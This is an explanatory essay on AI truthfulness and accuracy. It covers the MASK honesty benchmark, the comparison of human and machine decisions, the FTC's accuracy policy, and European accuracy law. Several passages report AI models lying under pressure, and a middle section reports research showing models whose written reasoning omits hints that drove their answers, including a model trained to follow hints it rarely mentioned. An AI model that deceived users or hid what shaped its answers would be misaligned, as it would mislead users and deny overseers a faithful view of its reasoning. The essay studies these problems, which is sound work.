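Small differences between models mean little, since human reviewers agreed with the automatic scoring in only 86.4% of a sample of 150 cases. A model's score also depends on whether it is the share of honest answers or the share of cases without a lie. If a model answers honestly in 40 cases out of 100, avoids the question in 30 and lies in 30, it scores 40% on the first measure and 70% on the second. A model that refused to answer anything would score 0% on the first and 100% on the second. The test does not measure lies of omission, although *The MASK Benchmark* acknowledges that these can also manipulate what people believe.

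Its definition of a lie includes an intention to make somebody believe a falsehood. The examples are written so that the output could plausibly deceive someone, but the test doesn't measure what the model intended. If a press officer orders a false statement and the model writes it, the press officer is the one lying under the proxy view. That defence works less well when the model gives the falsehood directly to a user who is relying on it, as in some of the examples.

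Results published in 2026 vary widely. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) found that a coding model from Meta was honest about 45% of the time, similar to most of the models it was compared with. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b reached 88.3%. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) raised the honesty of Llama-3.3-70B from 53.6% to as much as 81.2% by adjusting the model's internal numbers while it was answering. The gains were smaller on questions about statistics. These results suggest that the low scores of 2025 came largely from how developers had trained their models, and that developers could raise them.

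Greater capability doesn't guarantee honesty. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarizes a study that used the same method and found large differences in honesty even between models of similar size and accuracy. It warns that better reasoning may help a model deceive people more skilfully.

A high honesty score may not carry over to other settings, either. *Lies We Can See* (2026) ran the public part of the test on 12 models that also played a game in which one player secretly works against the others. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, which scored high on honesty, won about as often as the average model as the secret opponent. With only 12 models, the study found no statistically significant relationship between the two results. Players agree to deception when they join such a game, so success at it isn't clearly dishonest.

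More fundamentally, the test assumes that a model believes what it says when it isn't under pressure. An evaluation simulator could pass as honest because it would give the answer its graders expect with or without pressure. A chatbot that had come to believe its own sales talk could pass too, because it would repeat that talk either way.

### Do language models care whether they are right?

In *On Bullshit*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished the liar, who pays attention to the truth because he wants to hide it, from the bullshitter, who doesn't care whether what he says is true as long as it serves his purpose. In *ChatGPT is Bullshit* (2024), Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued that "bullshit" describes what language models produce better than "lies" or "hallucinations" does, because their makers designed them to produce text that looks human, without concern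 for whether it is true.

This is a fair description of the first stage of training, which rewards a model for predicting what somebody wrote, true or not. Defenders of chatbots can reply that training doesn't end there. Butlin and Viebahn think that later training can give a model's outputs the function of being correct, even though they deny that the model asserts anything. The probing experiments also count against complete indifference to truth, since they found internal states that distinguish true sentences from false ones and affect what the models say.

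A bullshitter can know the truth. Someone who gives the right figure to a friend and a flattering one to a client, depending only on what each conversation calls for, doesn't seem to care much about truth in either. So although a model has to represent the truth in order to contradict it, the lies recorded under pressure don't necessarily show that it cares about the truth.

We can test for this by changing the facts and leaving the pressure the same. Suppose a company asks a model to tell customers that a heater is safe. If the model says so whether its information shows that the heater is safe or that it is a fire risk, its statement doesn't depend on the truth. Evans and colleagues define a lie by an AI system in almost the same way, as a false statement that depends strongly on what benefits the speaker and hardly at all on the facts. Frankfurt would probably call that bullshit, but customers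 need protection from it whatever it is called.

A model that passed this test would be sensitive to the truth, but it might not care about the truth in the way that Bernard Williams or Almotahari has in mind. Almotahari cites John Haugeland's remark that computers "don't give a damn", and testing what a model says under different conditions can't refute that. The test can show whether people can rely on the model, and caring matters to them mostly as a reason to expect that they can.

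### What the developers ask for

Developers' rules combine the two standards. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, says that Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone it deals with. This rules out white lies and false impressions created with true statements, so the remark about the mail would break the rule. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec tell models not to mislead users by saying things they know to be untrue or by withholding information that would significantly change a user's understanding. Users can override this default, whereas Anthropic's rule is close to absolute. Both allow fiction and role-play, where nobody is sincerely asserting anything.

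These rules about lying depend on what the model believes, so a chatbot that believed the insurance covered floods could say so without breaking them. Anthropic's document partly closes this gap because it also asks Claude to follow the evidence and to be no more confident than it allows. The chatbot would then be at fault for not checking the policy.

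## Do human decisions meet the standard asked of machines?

If a bank stops using its learned system, its loan officers will have to judge the applications. Two of them have already fallen short of truthfulness, one by lying to the baker about why she refused him and the other by vouching for a friend without checking. A machine can fall short too and still do better than the people it replaces. To compare them fairly, we need to know how often people are right and whether the reasons they give are their real ones.

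### Experts against formulas

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of predicting what somebody will do. In clinical prediction, an expert studies the facts about the person and forms a judgement. In statistical prediction, a formula combines the facts. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) begins with a typical subject, parole, in Pennsylvania, where the board considered prisoners for release once they had served half of their maximum sentence. To estimate how likely a prisoner was to reoffend, a board member could read the prisoner's file and make a judgement, or a clerk could enter a few facts from the file into a formula.

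Meehl found only about twenty studies that had compared experts with formulas, and the formulas almost always did at least as well. Later research supported this. In a 1996 preface, which *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes, he reported that no more than 5% of 136 studies favoured the expert. The gap was usually modest, though. William Grove and colleagues, who collected those studies, found in 2000 that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, and that in many studies the two did about equally well.

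One advantage of a formula is that it always gives the same answer to the same facts, while an expert may weigh them differently after a bad night's sleep. Meehl accepted that an expert should sometimes overrule the formula. Suppose a formula correctly predicts that a professor goes to the cinema on nine Fridays out of ten. Somebody who knows that the professor has just broken his leg shouldn't rely on it. But experts treat too many cases as exceptions. The plumber's bill was a good reason to overrule a forecast about the baker, but the officer who remembered his football friend as a decent man probably thought he had a good reason too.

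People do especially badly at spotting dishonesty. Lai and Tan (2019), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, used 1,600 hotel reviews, half genuine and half written by people paid to invent them. In earlier research on these reviews, people had done no better than chance. A simple formula that gave each word a weight was right 87% of the time. When Lai and Tan showed people the formula's predictions and told them how accurate it was, their accuracy rose by almost half but stayed below the formula's. They warn that other kinds of deception may be much harder for a machine to detect.

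### What would the jailed defendants have done?

American judges decide millions of times a year whether to jail or release a defendant before trial, based on what he would do if released. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained a system on past cases and simulated what would have happened if it had made the decisions. The system could have cut crime by up to 24.7% while jailing as many people as the judges did, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no rise in crime. It could have achieved such gains while reducing racial disparities.

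The central difficulty is that nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done. Suppose two young men have the same age, charge and record. The judge releases the one whose parents and employer came to court, and jails the other, who came alone. Because their recorded details match, a system trained only on the released man's good behaviour will rate both as low risk. If the judge was right to worry about the second man, the simulation will release him and fail to count the crime he would have committed.

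Kleinberg and colleagues solved part of this problem by relying on the fact that cases reach judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. Suppose each sees 100. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 20 commit a crime, and the strict judge releases 80, of whom 16 do. Now let the system choose 10 of the lenient judge's 90 to jail. If 8 of those 10 went on to offend, that leaves 80 people free and 12 crimes, four fewer than under the strict judge. This comparison involves no guesswork, because all 90 were released and whether they offended is on record. It also keeps the number of releases equal, which matters because a judge who jails more people will see less crime even if he is no better at telling who is dangerous.

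But this test only covers jailing more people than a lenient judge does. To jail 41.9% fewer people, the system would have to release some whom judges had jailed, and researchers can only estimate what those people would have done if released. Judges may also care about things the system doesn't predict, such as whether a crime is violent, but the simulated rules reduced violent crime too. All these figures come from a simulation, and in a real court a judge could overrule the system.

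### Untrained people against a risk score

A result from the same year seemed to point the other way. In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) found that COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict reoffending, was no more accurate than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice. They recruited 400 people online and asked each to read 50 short descriptions of real defendants and predict who would commit another crime within two years. On average, these people were right 62% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS.

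Dressel and Farid also pointed out that COMPAS collects 137 facts about each defendant, and that a formula using only two was just as accurate. Its seller, equivant, replied in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of the 137 play no part in the prediction. That corrects the description of COMPAS but doesn't make the tool any more accurate.

In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020), Lin, Jung and colleagues suspected that the experiment had made the task unusually easy. The descriptions gave only five facts, all of them useful: sex, age, the current charge, and the numbers of earlier adult and juvenile offences. Participants also learned after each answer whether they were right. A judge must cope with lawyers' statements and the defendant's manner in court, and may never find out how a case ended. Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with and without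 this feedback, and also asked about violent crime alone.

| What people had to predict | People with feedback | People without feedback | COMPAS | Always predicting "no arrest" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any new arrest | 64% | 62% | 65% | 52% |
| An arrest for a violent crime | 83% | 60% | 89% | 89% |

The first row confirms the original result. In the second row, only 11% of the defendants were arrested again, and participants overestimated the risk even though the researchers repeatedly told them how low it was. COMPAS did no better than a rule that predicts "no arrest" for everyone, so its 89% accuracy isn't evidence of much skill.

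Ranking defendants by risk is a more informative test. Using data from another state, Lin and colleagues gave people ten additional facts about each defendant, such as employment and drinking. The half of defendants that people considered riskiest included 58% of those who later returned to prison, compared with 50% expected from a random half. The riskiest half chosen by the LSI-R, a commercial tool, included 74%. Untrained people can therefore match a formula when they are given only the few facts that matter, but they fall behind when they have to sort through more. None of the participants was acting as a judge, so these experiments don't measure how well judges predict.

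### Which people, and at what task?

Hardt and Recht doubt that "human accuracy" is a well-defined quantity. In 2015 researchers announced that their model was the first to surpass human performance on ImageNet. The human error rate of 5.1% came from one person who had practised on 500 pictures. A second person, who had practised on 100, had an error rate of 12%. A more careful study later found that only models from 2020 matched the best human labeller. On the 590 classes of objects, that person had an error rate below 1% and beat every model. Other classes, such as the 118 breeds of dog, were much harder.

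According to *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022), the best models had overtaken this labeller on the test as a whole, though the labeller was still slightly ahead on objects. Whether the person or the model scored higher had depended on which person took the test, how long they had practised, and how many images of dogs it included.

Hardt and Recht also object that such contests take the task for granted. Some American courts want to predict which defendants will miss their court dates, in order to jail them in advance. But people often miss court because they have no transport or childcare, or can't leave work. A court that helped with these problems might not need the prediction, however accurate a person or a machine could make it.

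The systems in these studies are older and simpler than today's leading AI models, though courts still use some of them. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, a 2025 paper by Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft, tested a much more capable system on a task closer to professional work. The test used 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. For each case, the doctor or AI system started with a short description of the patient, asked questions, ordered tests and decided when to give a diagnosis. Twenty-one experienced doctors were right about 20% of the time. A system in which OpenAI's o3 model played a panel of doctors with different roles was right about 80% of the time and spent less on tests.

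Unlike an exam that supplies all the facts, this exercise rewards knowing what to find out. But the doctors were generalists who weren't allowed to look anything up or ask a colleague, and in practice they would have sent many of these patients to a specialist. The exercise also included no healthy patients, so it couldn't show how often either side would have diagnosed an illness that wasn't there.

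An average for "people" also hides how much they differ. In 1974 Anthony Partridge and William Eldridge gave 50 American federal judges the same case files and asked them to set sentences. In one extortion case the sentences ranged from three years in prison to twenty years and a $65,000 fine. A sentence is a ruling, so none of them was false. Asylum decisions are more troubling because they depend on findings about who qualifies. *Refugee Roulette* (2007), by Jaya Ramji-Nogales and colleagues, found that Colombian applicants in Miami had a 5% chance of asylum with one judge and an 88% chance with another in the same building. Unless the two judges saw very different applicants, at least one was often wrong.

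The same judge may also treat similar cases differently from one day to the next. A fixed formula can't do that, but another equally accurate formula might have given a different answer, as with the 78 Catalan prison models.

### The reasons people give

A judge can at least explain her decision, but her explanation may be wrong. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977) describe an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings in a row. The pairs were identical, but 40% of shoppers chose the pair on the far right and only 12% the pair on the far left. When the researchers asked why, nobody mentioned position. When they asked directly whether position could have affected the choice, nearly everybody said no.

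In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people photographs of two faces and asked which was more attractive. Sometimes they used sleight of hand to give the person the other photograph, then asked why he had chosen it. People noticed no more than about a quarter of these swaps. When they missed a swap, they defended a choice they hadn't made, an effect known as choice blindness. One said he liked the woman's earrings, but the woman he had really chosen wasn't wearing any.

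These people had Sincerity, in Williams's sense, but they were wrong about why they had chosen as they did. Their choices were trivial, though, and a loan officer who has spent a week on an application probably knows more about her reasons. The officer who called the baker's suppliers, for example, could point to that call.

Bias and rationalization can still affect serious decisions. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, cite research finding that prejudicial news coverage affects judges much as it affects jurors, despite their efforts to ignore it. They add that a judge who has already settled on a fair outcome may search for precedents to support it. The precedent she cites may justify the decision without having led her to it.

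### The reasons language models give

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text may not be an accurate record of how they reached the answer. Researchers test it much as Nisbett and Wilson tested the shoppers. They change something, see whether the answer changes, and check whether the explanation mentions what they changed.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one of the answers. If a model switched to the hinted answer when the hint was added, the hint had probably caused the switch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25% of such cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned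 it, so the omissions weren't just due to brevity.

In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on questions with hints that pointed to wrong answers, and rewarded it for giving those answers. It learned to follow the hints more than 99% of the time. In five of the six versions, the model's use of the hints appeared in its reasoning in fewer than 2% of cases.

A model can follow a simple hint without working anything out, so the hint need not appear in its reasoning. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tried more complicated hints in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). When a model had to work through several steps to use the hint, those steps nearly always appeared in its written reasoning. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025) tested how well a reader of a model's reasoning can tell what the model is doing. Readers could do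 this fairly well but not perfectly for most leading models of the time. Longer reasoning and a follow-up question to the model both helped. The researchers warned that changes in training could make the reasoning less informative.

A bank should worry most about influences that are easy for a language model to use, because the model's written reasoning may leave them out. Suppose a model reads an applicant's file and recommends refusing her a loan, but would have recommended approval if she had lived in a different postcode. Using a postcode takes no calculation, so the written reasoning may discuss only her debts. The bank can check for this influence by changing the postcode and running the file again, several times if the model's answers vary. It can't do the same with a loan officer, who would remember the file.

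### Is there a double standard?

Zerilli and colleagues argue that critics hold machines to a standard people have never met. A judge explains a sentence by naming the factors that mattered most. People accept this without asking what her neurons were doing, even though she may be mistaken about those factors. If the main factors in a learned system's decision can be identified in the same way, Zerilli and colleagues think that should normally be enough. How much explanation we demand should depend on what is at stake, whether a person or a machine decides.

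Some evidence suggests that people judge human and machine decisions differently. In *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms*, a study of credit scoring and predictions of reoffending, participants underestimated how many mistakes such systems make and said they would accept even fewer than they had guessed. Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, describes research by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who think people object to unexplained algorithms because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide.

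But an explanation isn't enough if it names the wrong factors. In a later paper, *Explaining machine learning decisions*, Zerilli classes humans with neural networks as systems whose workings even an expert can't follow. He argues that we can often accept an explanation of such a system without knowing its inner workings, provided the explanation tracks how the system behaves. An explanation that mentions only debts fails this test if changing the postcode would have changed the answer, and the shoppers' explanations fail it too.

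Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts that people are opaque but thinks their opacity is safer than that of machines. Human minds evolved slowly and in similar conditions, so they go wrong in familiar ways, whereas learned systems change quickly and differ in their data and goals. Hill's most extreme example is an AI that turns the universe into paper clips. The COVID-19 classifiers are a less extreme case, since they could diagnose an infection from the style of a marker at the edge of the X-ray. A tired radiologist may miss an infection, but she wouldn't make that mistake. The Miami judges suggest that people are less uniform than Hill says, but a lawyer can still know to look for harshness or prejudice.

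Another reply is that people can answer for what they do. Scantamburlo, Charlesworth and Cristianini (2018), in *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences*, stress that the public must be able to challenge officials and expose how they used their powers. Zerilli and colleagues respond that we threaten people with dismissal or disgrace because they have motives to behave badly, and a machine without such motives doesn't need the threat. That overlooks the motives of those who build and sell the machine, like the bank that rewards a chatbot for selling insurance. Besides deterring bad behaviour, responsibility gives a refused applicant someone who has to listen to her and correct any mistake.

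Being able to question a person helps less than it seems to, because people can invent answers and sincerely believe them. Listeners also don't always notice when a reason is empty. Zerilli and colleagues cite a 1978 experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues in which a stranger asked to jump the queue for a photocopier. People were more willing to agree if the stranger added "because I have to make copies".

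The better argument for questioning people is that a question can bring up something new. The loan officer can read the plumber's bill and change her mind, while a formula with no variable for burst pipes can't take the bill into account. A language model can read the bill, so this difference between people and machines is shrinking, though the bank would still have to test whether the bill changes the model's answer.

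The last reply is that one faulty system can repeat its error at every bank that uses it. If one loan officer in twenty distrusts bakers for no good reason, a baker who applies to three banks has only a one in 8,000 chance of meeting three such officers. But if all three banks buy the same system, and it has learned to distrust bakers, all three will refuse him. Even if only one system in twenty had this fault, so that a baker's risk on a first application was the same as with human officers, those refused by the first bank because of it would also be refused by the other two.

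Zerilli and colleagues answer that some human decisions, such as a supreme court's, also affect millions, and that larger stakes call for more openness whether a person or a machine decides. This is a fair answer, but it means that a system used by every bank should meet a higher standard than a single loan officer. So should a large bank's head office when it sets policy for all its branches.

They also accept that a stricter standard for machines would probably be justified if AI became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people. Regulators could then reasonably require AI to perform as well as it can, not just as well as people do. The diagnosis exercise suggests that AI may already be much more accurate than people at some tasks. A stricter standard is also easier for a machine to meet, because people can test it more thoroughly. A bank can run ten thousand old applications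 through its system overnight with only the postcodes changed. A bank that hasn't done this can't excuse itself on the grounds that nobody tests loan officers that way.

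## What happens when the law treats accuracy as truthfulness?

Suppose the bank runs ten thousand old applications through its system, finds that the postcode alone led to some refusals, and corrects the system. Most people would say it had removed a mistake. But American officials have argued since late 2025 that changing a system to avoid discrimination can make true outputs false, and that a company may be deceiving its customers if it doesn't tell them about such changes. European laws also require accuracy, but in other senses.

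### An order about "truthful outputs"

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, on 11 December 2025. The order mainly aims to limit state laws on AI. It singles out a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination", on the grounds that the law may "force AI models to produce false results" so that companies can avoid treating or affecting protected groups differently. The order gave the Federal Trade Commission, the federal consumer protection agency, 90 days to explain when federal law overrides state laws that "require alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models".

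That phrase assumes that the output was truthful before anyone altered it. The order doesn't define "truthful", and an unaltered output may be a false finding, a forecast from a model trained on the wrong labels, or a ruling, which can't be true or false. An earlier order, from July 2025, covered only what the government buys. It told federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking", which the fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) explained as being truthful and giving priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity.

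### The FTC's argument

The FTC published its answer, the *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on 1 July 2026, more than three months late. The statement relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, a long-standing ban on deceptive business practices. The FTC considers a practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions.

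The argument starts from the FTC's view that AI companies have told customers, openly or by implication, that their systems "aim to produce the best output possible given technological and resource constraints". PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) reports that the agency cites slogans such as xAI's "truth-seeking AI companion" and a figure that more than 90% of users don't check the answers. People who ask about an illness or a mortgage therefore tend to accept the answer as the system's best attempt. If the company has secretly trained the system to put another goal first, it has misled them, whether for profit, for politics or to comply with a state law.

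This is a good argument when the hidden goal is clear-cut. Suppose the bank advertises its chatbot as an impartial adviser but trains it to recommend the bank's own insurance. Customers can't discover this from the answers, which may all sound plausible and may sometimes be right. Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026), in *Comments of TechFreedom*, oppose the FTC's proposal on behalf of a technology think tank but accept that product advice based on a hidden financial interest may be deceptive. The FTC claims that a hidden ideological goal misleads customers in the same way. One supporter, the conservative group America First Legal, urged the agency to adopt the statement "in full", according to CyberScoop. The group claims that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models present liberal values as if they were neutral.

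The FTC assumes that people usually want truth and accuracy from an AI system without having to ask, but it sets no minimum accuracy score. Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* explains that the agency accepts that systems must balance accuracy against goals such as brevity and clarity, and that users sometimes want output that isn't true, such as fiction. Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026) notes that hallucinations caused by the limits of the technology don't break the law by themselves, though a company may break it by misstating how often they occur. A ban on negligent falsehoods would be stricter because it would also cover unintended errors that a system could have avoided.

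It can be hard to separate error from design. Developers choose how to grade their models, and Kalai and colleagues showed that common ways of grading favour models that guess. If a company keeps the model that guesses more because it scores higher, the model's false answers are partly a result of that choice. PYMNTS's *The FTC Is Coming for AI’s Honesty Problem* adds that the FTC has no test for telling an honest mistake from a deliberate one, since AI systems already give different answers to the same question. Investigators could look for evidence in a company's training instructions and internal messages, but its customers can't.

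A company may still pursue other goals if it tells customers about them. According to National Law Review's *FTC Issues Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Output Steering* (2026), the notice has to "dispel the notion that the system is designed to give the best answer possible". A sentence in the terms of service isn't enough, and the more surprising the goal, the more prominent and persistent the notice must be.

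So despite its title, the statement is mostly about whether the company, as the speaker, is sincere. A company would comply if it built a mediocre system in good faith and described it candidly, but might not if it hid an important goal, even if most of its system's answers were true.

The FTC comes closer to equating accuracy with truthfulness when it discusses Colorado. The state's legislature replaced its original law in May 2026, after xAI sued to block it and the US Department of Justice joined the case. The new version takes effect on 1 January 2027 and adds rules on disclosure and consumer rights, but the FTC thinks it raises many of the same concerns. The agency believes companies that fear liability for uneven results across protected groups may distort accurate outputs to make the results more even. It says complying with state law is no defence for companies that do this without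 telling customers. In its announcement, the FTC (2026) argued that federal law overrides Colorado's wherever the two conflict.

The public comment period closed on 31 July 2026. PYMNTS later reported that the FTC had neither finalized the proposal nor said when it might, and no final version seems to have appeared by late November. Even a final statement would only announce how the agency intends to apply existing law.

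### Is there an unaltered output?

In a joint letter, the attorneys general of 20 states and the District of Columbia asked the FTC not to adopt the statement (Massachusetts Attorney General, 2026). They argue that AI outputs are never neutral because developers shape them by selecting the training data, by further training and by giving the model instructions, each of which can introduce bias. The law firm ZwillGen's article *Truth Isn’t a Factory Setting* (2026) also argues that the FTC misunderstands how companies build AI systems and what "accurate" means.

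Language models are a clear example, because a model that imitates what people wrote will also repeat popular myths. A developer who trains the model to stop repeating one of those myths makes its output truer by altering it.

The FTC could reply that it objects to hidden goals, not to training as such. That is a fair defence of its theory of deception, but not of the executive order's phrase. To know whether an alteration changed a truthful output, someone has to establish what was true independently of the model's original output.

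### A correction that lowers the score

Consumer lawyers also dispute the idea that removing bias makes a system less accurate. In *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, the National Consumer Law Center argues that this idea contradicts more than a decade of research on AI systems. Whether removing bias reduces accuracy in a particular case depends on how well the labels record what the system's user wants to know.

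Suppose a call centre wants to hire people who will solve customers' problems. It trains a system on 200 former employees, half under 50 and half older. The inputs are each person's age and score on an aptitude test, and the labels are managers' ratings of "good" or "poor". Later, the company checks the call records to see who actually solved problems.

The ratings agree with the call records for 180 employees, and the system gets 158 of them right. The other 20 are older people with middling test scores. Fourteen of them did the job well, but their managers rated only four of the 20 as good. The system has learned to reject such people, although it accepts younger people with the same scores. Its rejections of all 20 match 16 of the managers' ratings but only six of the call records.

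The company then corrects the system so that it accepts older people with middling scores too. For these 20, it now matches four ratings and 14 call records.

| | Matches the managers' ratings | Right about who did the job well |
|---|---|---|
| Before the correction | 174 of 200 (87%) | 164 of 200 (82%) |
| After the correction | 162 of 200 (81%) | 172 of 200 (86%) |

The system now better predicts who will solve customers' problems, which is what the employer wanted to know. But its accuracy measured against the ratings fell by six points, so someone who relied on that measure would conclude that the company had made the system worse in order to hire more older people.

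If the managers had been right about the 20 older employees, the same correction would have made the system worse at this, lowering both figures from 87% to 81%. A company that made the change anyway while advertising the best available prediction of performance would fit the FTC's description. We can't distinguish the two cases from the ratings alone, so we have to check the labels to tell whether a correction suppresses the truth.

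The company might have to change the system in either case, because rejecting people for their age can be illegal. The attorneys general cite iTutorGroup, which agreed to pay $365,000 in 2023 to settle a federal case over software that automatically screened out older applicants. They argue that customers expect the products they buy to comply with the law. If that is right, such a change is consistent with what customers expect, even when it lowers accuracy. A company could still deceive them if it claimed otherwise in its advertising.

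### Who would judge the answers?

TechFreedom objects mainly to the government judging at all. In 2004 the FTC received a petition to investigate Fox News over its slogan "Fair and Balanced". The chairman, Timothy Muris, declined because nobody could evaluate the complaint without evaluating the news. Szóka and colleagues think claims that a chatbot is objective raise the same difficulty, and they cite a 2024 Supreme Court opinion that it is not the government's job to correct private speech it considers biased. In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) object on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth". Evans and colleagues had the same worry about their own proposal for judging AI statements.

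The objection is strongest for questions with no agreed answer. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*, gives the example of advice about a marriage, where the FTC has no single best output against which to measure a distortion. But the FTC has long judged claims that people can check. In a 1967 case against the publisher Rodale Press, it challenged advertisements promising that readers of a health book could prevent most diseases, but did not challenge the book's contents. More recently, it acted against DoNotPay, which claimed its chatbot could replace a human lawyer.

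Sayyed would limit the new policy to claims of this kind, such as a claim that a system consulted the sources it named or avoided data it was supposed to ignore. If the bank tells applicants it doesn't use their postcodes, the FTC could test that without deciding which loans are fair. The limited policy would protect customers from many false claims, but it wouldn't help much against a chatbot with a subtle political slant.

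He also criticizes the FTC for applying its principle selectively. Its examples of hidden goals include "equity" and "left-wing ideology", but it exempts some safety refusals and limits imposed for cybersecurity. An undisclosed safety rule can also keep a customer from getting what she asked for. The exemptions may be sensible, but the FTC would need evidence that customers expect those limits and don't expect the others. The figure about unchecked answers shows that people rely on AI systems, but it doesn't show what they think developers trained those systems to do. People may already expect a chatbot to balance accuracy against safety and the law.

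The claim about Colorado has a simpler weakness, which is that a company could obey both state and federal law. The FTC accepts that a clear notice can prevent deception, so the company could follow Colorado's law and tell its customers what it had done. The attorneys general add that only Congress or the courts can decide that federal law overrides a state's, and that the FTC can't do so with a policy statement.

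### Accurate data about a person

European data protection law is less concerned with what a company promised. Since 2018, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has required organisations to keep personal data (any information about an identifiable person) accurate and, where necessary, up to date. They must take "every reasonable step" to correct or erase data that are inaccurate for the purpose they serve, and people have a right to demand corrections.

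What counts as an error can depend on the purpose of the data. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant who wanted to see his exam script. Under an earlier law with a similar rule, the court held that his answers were his personal data. But he couldn't use the right to correction to fix his wrong answers, because the script was meant to record what he knew on the day of the exam.

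This law helps our loan applicant most when the bank has recorded her debts wrongly, because the bank must then correct the record. The law is harder to apply to the forecast of whether she will repay, since neither repayment nor default would prove the forecast wrong.

The UK kept the GDPR's accuracy principle after leaving the EU. In its guidance on AI, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, uses "statistical accuracy" for how often a system's answers match correctly labelled test data, and reserves "accuracy" for the legal duty about personal data. A system needn't be right every time to comply with that duty, but organisations should mark its outputs in their records as statistically informed guesses so that nobody mistakes them for facts. A bank may therefore record a borrower's 30% chance of default as a forecast, but it shouldn't record that she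 will default.

The accuracy principle thus enforces truthfulness, in its plainest sense, for statements about particular people. The duty to take reasonable steps also resembles Williams's virtue of Accuracy, although an organisation can fulfil the duty out of fear of a fine.

### When a chatbot invents a crime

This law is hard to apply to language models because they produce statements about people without looking them up in a record that somebody could correct. In April 2024 noyb, an Austrian privacy group, complained to the Austrian authority that ChatGPT kept giving a wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could block certain answers about him but couldn't correct the date. The Austrian authority passed the complaint to its Irish counterpart, which said in March 2025 that it was still working on the case.

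That month noyb filed a more serious complaint in Norway. A man had asked ChatGPT about himself, and it produced a false story that he had murdered two of his sons and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. The story had his home town and the number and sex of his children right. By the time of the complaint, ChatGPT could search the web and no longer produced the story, but noyb argued that the false information might still be in the model.

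Regulators have disagreed about whether a model contains such information. In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority argued that language models don't store personal data, so people's rights apply to a system's inputs and outputs, not to the model itself. That December, the European Data Protection Board said that a model trained on personal data isn't always anonymous and that regulators must look at each case. If the Hamburg view is right, a company could satisfy the Norwegian man by making sure its chatbot never repeats the story. If his data are in the model, he might be able to demand more, though correcting one fact among billions of fitted numbers is much harder than editing a bank's table.

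Companies often respond by warning users that a chatbot can make mistakes. A task force of the European authorities concluded in May 2024 that such warnings are useful but not enough to comply with the accuracy principle. Under the FTC's approach, by contrast, a notice that changes what customers expect can prevent deception. A warning may stop a reader from believing that the Norwegian man is a murderer, but the statement about him is still false.

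### An appropriate level of accuracy

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses "accuracy" in the engineers' sense. Article 15 requires providers of high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy" and maintain it throughout the system's life. High-risk systems include many used for hiring and for judging creditworthiness. The instructions for use must also state the system's level of accuracy and how it was measured. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them for such systems until as late as December 2027.

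The Act sets no general figure for an appropriate level of accuracy. A fixed percentage would make little sense, because a lender's accuracy score depends partly on how many applicants would repay. But providers must publish a figure, and this also requires some honesty from them, because buyers can check what they claim.

The provider of the call centre's original system could report 87% accuracy, and the figure would correctly measure agreement with the managers' ratings. But Article 10 of the Act also requires training and test data to be relevant to the system's purpose and, as far as possible, free of errors, and providers must check the data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination. A provider that followed Article 10 properly would have reason to compare the ratings with the call records before publishing its figure. It could then correct the system, report accuracy against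 the call records, and explain why agreement with the ratings had fallen.
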